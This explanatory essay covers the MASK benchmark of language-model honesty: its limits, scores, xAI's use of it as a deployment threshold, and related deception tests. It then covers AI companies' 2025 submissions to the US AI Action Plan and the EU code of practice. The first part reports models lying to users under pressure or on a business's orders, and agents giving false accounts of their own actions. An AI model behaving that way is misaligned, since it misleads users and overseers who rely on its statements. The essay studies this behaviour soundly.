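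Ren and colleagues had tried to head this off by removing obviously fictional scenarios. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether its answer had been truthful. Excluding evasions, its replies matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. This is good evidence that GPT-4o could tell its statements were false, but weaker evidence that it intended to deceive, since an actor would also admit that their lines were untrue.

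A model that misleads customers because a business told it to is following orders, but the customers still receive a false statement and have no way of knowing it is false. Few people would excuse a salesman for doing the same. It therefore seems right to count these cases as lies when testing whether users can trust a model. They are much weaker evidence of whether a model would deceive its own developer, because the model is doing as it was told. In a third of the private items, the user asks for disinformation or for more of a misleading draft, and may know that the text is false. Those items come closer to measuring whether a model will help someone else deceive.

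Smith and colleagues also show that a prompt can apparently change what a model believes. If so, a model could give conflicting answers in two conversations and be honest in both. MASK's consistency checks can't rule this out, because all the belief questions come in a neutral setting. Scale Labs says the makers removed prompts containing information that could legitimately change a belief, which should exclude the obvious cases. Asking about the belief again in the pressured conversation wouldn't settle the less obvious ones, because the model would answer under the same pressure.

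### Scores and uses since then

The March 2025 scores are out of date. Scale AI's *MASK* (2025), a September 2025 copy of the leaderboard, already listed a top score of 96.1%, and 95.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 when it reasoned before answering. By October 2026 the top score was 96.3%, and the four leading entries were statistically indistinguishable. MASK is no longer much use for ranking the best models, but it can still identify weak ones, such as Llama 4 Maverick, from 2025, which scored 49.7%.

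A preview of a 2026 replication, *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, describes full runs on seven newer models. Most still fit the old trend, in which honesty falls as training compute grows. Two were far above the trend in honesty and also ranked at or near the top for accuracy. A capable model can therefore score well on honesty, and the difference probably comes from how developers train their models. The replication also notes that the judge models agreed with human annotators 86.4% of the time, so small differences in score may not mean much.

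xAI went furthest in relying on the benchmark. Its 2025 Risk Management Framework made a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK a condition for deploying a model. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", the danger that the limit was supposed to address. The wording is strong, but the objection is sound, because a model can mislead users on request without having any dangerous aims of its own, and the reverse is also possible.

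xAI broke the limit a week after publishing the framework, when it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. According to a closing note in the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI did not directly acknowledge breaking its own rule, but said the result raised no serious concerns because it did not expect the model to be widely used as a general assistant.

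The company, which now also goes by SpaceXAI, has since changed the test. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports dishonesty rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6 on "MASK-Rectified". In this version, an answer doesn't count as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and is aware of it. This answers the objection about actors, but a user who doesn't know about the role can still be misled. The new figures aren't comparable with the 71.9%, and the card doesn't separate the effect of the new grading from any real improvement in honesty.

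Researchers have also tested for dishonesty in other ways. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) used MASK alongside DeceptionBench, a newer test that also examines the reasoning a model writes out. In November 2025 Anthropic published tests of honesty and lie-detection methods on a varied set of dishonest models. The tests included ways of bringing out dishonesty without relying on pressure in the prompt. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with their success as the impostor in a game of deception. GPT-5 scored high on MASK but was about average as an impostor. The paper does not claim that MASK predicts success in the game, which is unsurprising because the game rewards skill at deceiving, while MASK measures readiness to lie.

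### What a duty not to lie would need

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI agents to have legal duties. *Law-Following AI* also argues for such duties, covering as broad a range as those that bind people. Enforcing a duty not to lie requires showing that a particular statement was a lie, but Ren and colleagues designed MASK to measure a general tendency. A model's average rate of lying could help a regulator decide whether it is fit for sale, though it would prove little about whether an agent lied to a particular customer.

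Neither the proposed duty nor the benchmark treats an omission as a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* acknowledges that omissions can also mislead people and that its scoring records them as evasions. An agent could therefore satisfy the duty and get a perfect honesty score while withholding what a customer needed to know.

With an AI model, unlike a human witness, investigators could put a neutral question to a fresh copy as many times as they liked, and the copy would remember nothing of the dispute. This should work well for public facts, such as a poverty rate or the known defects of a product. It won't work when an agent gives a false account of its own actions, because the fresh copy never took those actions and has no belief about them. In those cases, investigators would need records of what the agent did and what information it had at the time.

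## What AI companies asked of the White House, and the EU's draft code

In March 2025 the Trump administration was more interested in sparing AI developers new duties than in imposing any, such as a duty not to lie, and it was asking the public how to keep America ahead. Trump had signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 January, three days after taking office. The order gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan that would "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

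The Federal Register's *Request for Information* (2025), issued on 6 February, invited people to suggest policies by 15 March. Submissions could be up to 15 pages long and address about twenty topics, including chips, energy, intellectual property and export controls. The notice said the plan was meant to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies, so respondents knew which arguments the administration wanted to hear.

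The newsletter reported over 8,000 comments. The White House (2025) published more than 10,000 in April. The final count, excluding duplicates and irrelevant messages, is 10,068, according to *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information* from NITRD, the federal office that collected the comments.

### What the three companies asked for

Anthropic (2025) replied on 6 March. OpenAI's vice-president for global affairs sent its reply, Lehane (2025), on 13 March, and Google submitted its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) the same day. All three companies wanted help with electricity supply and wanted federal agencies to buy and use more AI, but they agreed much less on other issues.

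| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and infrastructure | New transmission lines, special zones with faster permits, tax credits and loans | Reform of permits and transmission, a better-connected grid | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, faster permits, use of federal land |
| State laws | Override state rules on frontier model security for companies that join a voluntary federal partnership | Override state laws that affect frontier models | Not addressed |
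| Copyright | Treat training on copyrighted work as fair use | Keep fair use and exceptions for text and data mining | Not addressed |
| Export controls | Keep the three-tier rule on chip exports, but move more countries into the top tier | "Balanced" controls that burden US cloud companies less | Restrict the H20 chip, allow fewer unreviewed orders, spend more on enforcement |
| Required testing | None; voluntary cooperation | None; voluntary evaluations | Yes, if there is evidence of critical national security risks |
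| Security of model weights | Security conditions for datacenters abroad; light controls on weights, if any | Research on datacenter and chip security, sharing of threat information | Intelligence sharing with labs, new security standards, export limits on some weights |

Anthropic expected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027. Its 50-gigawatt target allowed for several developers and for the power needed to run the models after training. Google cited a forecast that worldwide demand from AI datacenters would grow by nearly 40 gigawatts between 2024 and 2026, which is less than Anthropic was asking America alone to build.

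OpenAI proposed that companies voluntarily let the government study their models in return for federal preemption, a national law or policy that overrides state laws on the same matter. It counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and argued that states could enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. The only state rule it named as an example, California's SB 1047, had been vetoed by the governor in 2024. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that preemption "will require an act of Congress", so the White House could not have granted the request by itself.

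OpenAI made its boldest argument about fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. If Chinese developers could train on everything and American ones lost fair use, Lehane wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". This assumes that American companies would go without the material, when they could also pay for it. The argument is also too broad, since it would count against any rule that China ignores. Google argued, more conventionally, that licensing talks are long and unpredictable, and that scientists need AI trained on the scientific literature.

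The companies disagreed about the diffusion rule, an export rule from the last days of the Biden administration that sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy advanced chips. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers and use them to spread American AI, while shutting out China and its partners. Google thought the rule might do more harm than good. Anthropic wanted it tightened. It thought smugglers could exploit a provision that let a buyer in the middle tier order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review.

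Anthropic's case against the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, was more technical. The H20 is worse than the H100 for the first stage of training but very good at generating text. Developers now improve their models partly by having them produce huge numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones, so a chip that generates text quickly is also valuable for training.

Anthropic was also the only one of the three to raise the possibility of mandatory testing. It wanted the government first to build the expertise to judge whether models were dangerous, and then to require tests if the evidence called for them. As evidence, it reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons development, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about such weapons even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious.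 Google preferred voluntary tests by a company's home government, which other countries would then accept in place of their own.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, asked for far more. Its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) warned that people could lose control of AI and made third-party national security audits its first priority. A day later, *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025) said the audits should be compulsory. Anthropic would have waited for the government to gather evidence before deciding whether to require tests, while the Center for AI Policy wanted audits partly as a way to gather that evidence.

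### How well the newsletter read them

The Center for AI Safety advised readers to treat the three submissions as political documents, written with their audience in mind. It thought the companies had largely adopted the administration's hawkishness towards China and were using it to argue for public investment and lighter rules. It singled out OpenAI for avoiding the term "AI safety" entirely, though the company had often spoken publicly about the subject.

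That is a fair description of OpenAI's text. The phrase "AI safety" appears only in the name of the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested models, and OpenAI brings up China in support of all five of its proposals. Anthropic's submission also uses the word "safety" only in the names of institutes and of a report, although it says more about dangerous capabilities than the other two submissions combined. Both companies chose their wording to suit the White House, so the missing phrase is weak evidence of what either was willing to accept.

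The point about China fits Google poorly. Google wrote of a "global AI competition", but it named China only in a passage about patents. It followed the new mood by complaining that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". The newsletter's closing summary also says that the companies in general opposed copyright and state restrictions. Anthropic took no position on either, as the newsletter had noted about copyright a few paragraphs earlier.

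It is harder to tell whether OpenAI had changed its mind. The Center for AI Safety said the submission might be closer than the company's earlier public statements to what it had always told politicians in private.

### What the Action Plan granted

The administration published its plan, available in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), on 23 July 2025. It is closest to the companies' requests on infrastructure and the government's own use of AI. OpenAI had asked for exemptions from environmental review, and the administration promised new ones for datacenters. Anthropic had suggested building on federal land, and the administration told agencies to look for sites but set no target in gigawatts. Agencies are also to give frontier language models to all employees whose work could benefit, and statisticians are to study AI's effect on jobs, which Anthropic had also wanted.

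OpenAI and Google got only part of what they wanted on state laws. The plan tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funding, and to give less where the rules might make the funding less effective. It also says that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. LawAI, a legal research institute, welcomed this as much milder than a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate had just struck from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. But the plan does not define which laws count as burdensome, so a state could not be sure which of its laws would cost it funding.

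The companies got nothing in writing on copyright. The plan does not mention it, which left fair use to the courts and Congress.

The administration's export policy mostly matched what OpenAI had asked for, but without the tiers it had hoped to keep. The administration had abandoned the diffusion rule, and the plan offers complete packages of American chips, models and software to any country that joins "America's AI alliance". Anthropic got a promise of better enforcement and new controls on parts for chipmaking machines, but not the restriction it wanted on Nvidia's H20 chip. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60* reported that Nvidia's chief executive said the government had approved sales of the chip to China.

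Under the plan, government experts test models with developers who choose to cooperate. The AI Safety Institute survived, as Anthropic had asked, but was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The plan has it evaluate frontier models for cyber and weapons risks. OpenAI had offered voluntary cooperation in return for preemption, which the administration could not deliver, though it accepted the cooperation.

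Some of the plan's safety measures went beyond what the three companies had requested. Institutions with federal research money must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and the plan promises a research programme on how AI models work inside and how to control them. The Center for AI Safety called the plan's focus on safety surprisingly strong. It was less happy with the export policy, which it thought could give malicious actors access to dangerous capabilities unless the buying countries had good security.

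The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the center's advocacy arm, had asked for a programme built on *Superintelligence Strategy*, as described in *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI*. It wanted mandatory location checks on advanced chips, better intelligence on foreign AI projects, and offensive cyber capabilities to deter rivals from high-risk projects. The administration adopted some of the measures that MAIM would need, but not MAIM itself. Its plan commits the government to "explore" location checks and makes better intelligence a priority, but does not include the offensive cyber capabilities.

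It is unclear how much any submission influenced the plan. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected its own response. They do resemble it, but the administration was already loosening environmental rules before the plan came out, and with more than 10,000 replies, almost any policy would have matched somebody's request.

### Preemption, chips and testing since then

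Trump returned to preemption in November 2025 and called for a single federal standard. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), the order he signed the next month, made that the government's policy. But an executive order cannot preempt state law, which OpenAI's footnote said only Congress could do. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a Great American AI Act that would create a national framework. WLF (2026), a legal foundation in Washington, called it the latest attempt at preemption and thought the parties would have to compromise for it to succeed.

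Chip policy has since moved partway back towards Anthropic's position. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in datacenters that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). Chinese labs had been renting time abroad on Nvidia chips that they could not import. In early December Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill.

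Outside scrutiny has also advanced, though it is still voluntary. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments. (The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind.) Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Center for AI Policy had instead wanted the law to require audits focused on national security. Auditors could find a company's internal controls in good order without establishing what its models can do.

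### The EU's code of practice

Google's submission also asked the American government to oppose broad disclosure requirements "as contemplated in the EU", and OpenAI objected to European rules that let copyright owners opt out of AI training. On 11 March 2025, two days before both companies sent their replies, the European Commission had published the third draft of its code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI), which dealt with both subjects. Issue #50 of the newsletter mentioned the draft in one line among its links.

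The code explains how to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, to document the model and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers whose models could pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Act presumes such a risk when training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

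Independent experts, including Bengio, drafted the code over several rounds, with comments from companies, academics and campaigners. The third draft had 18 commitments. One on documentation and one on copyright applied to all providers, with some exemptions for open-source models. The other 16 covered safety and security for the few providers of the most advanced models.

The third draft had fewer broad commitments than the second, with detailed measures under each. It also had a standard documentation form and simpler copyright rules. Developers still had to examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Large-scale illegal discrimination moved to a list of risks they could choose to consider.

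That move angered civil society groups, who thought the drafters were treating fundamental rights as optional. Authors, publishers and musicians objected that the copyright section often asked only for "reasonable efforts". CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology companies, thought the draft still asked too much, particularly on outside risk assessments and disclosures that might expose trade secrets. The campaigners had the better argument about how the code was changing, since most of the changes between the two drafts reduced developers' obligations.

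The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, in separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. It condensed the 16 safety commitments to ten and kept the same four compulsory risks, which still don't include discrimination. The code still requires outside evaluation unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the developer has searched and found no qualified evaluator. Signatories also promise to respect machine-readable opt-outs when they collect training data from the web, the kind of rule OpenAI had complained about in March.

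OpenAI signed the code anyway, as did Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them, by demanding information and imposing fines, on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or policing, but not these duties.

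The US government began by asking AI companies what they wanted, while the EU had experts write a code setting out what companies should do. Both governments now rely on companies to sign agreements. A developer that leaves the European code must still comply with the AI Act, whereas the White House accord is entirely voluntary. Meta refused to sign the European code but is one of the six companies that agreed to the White House accord.
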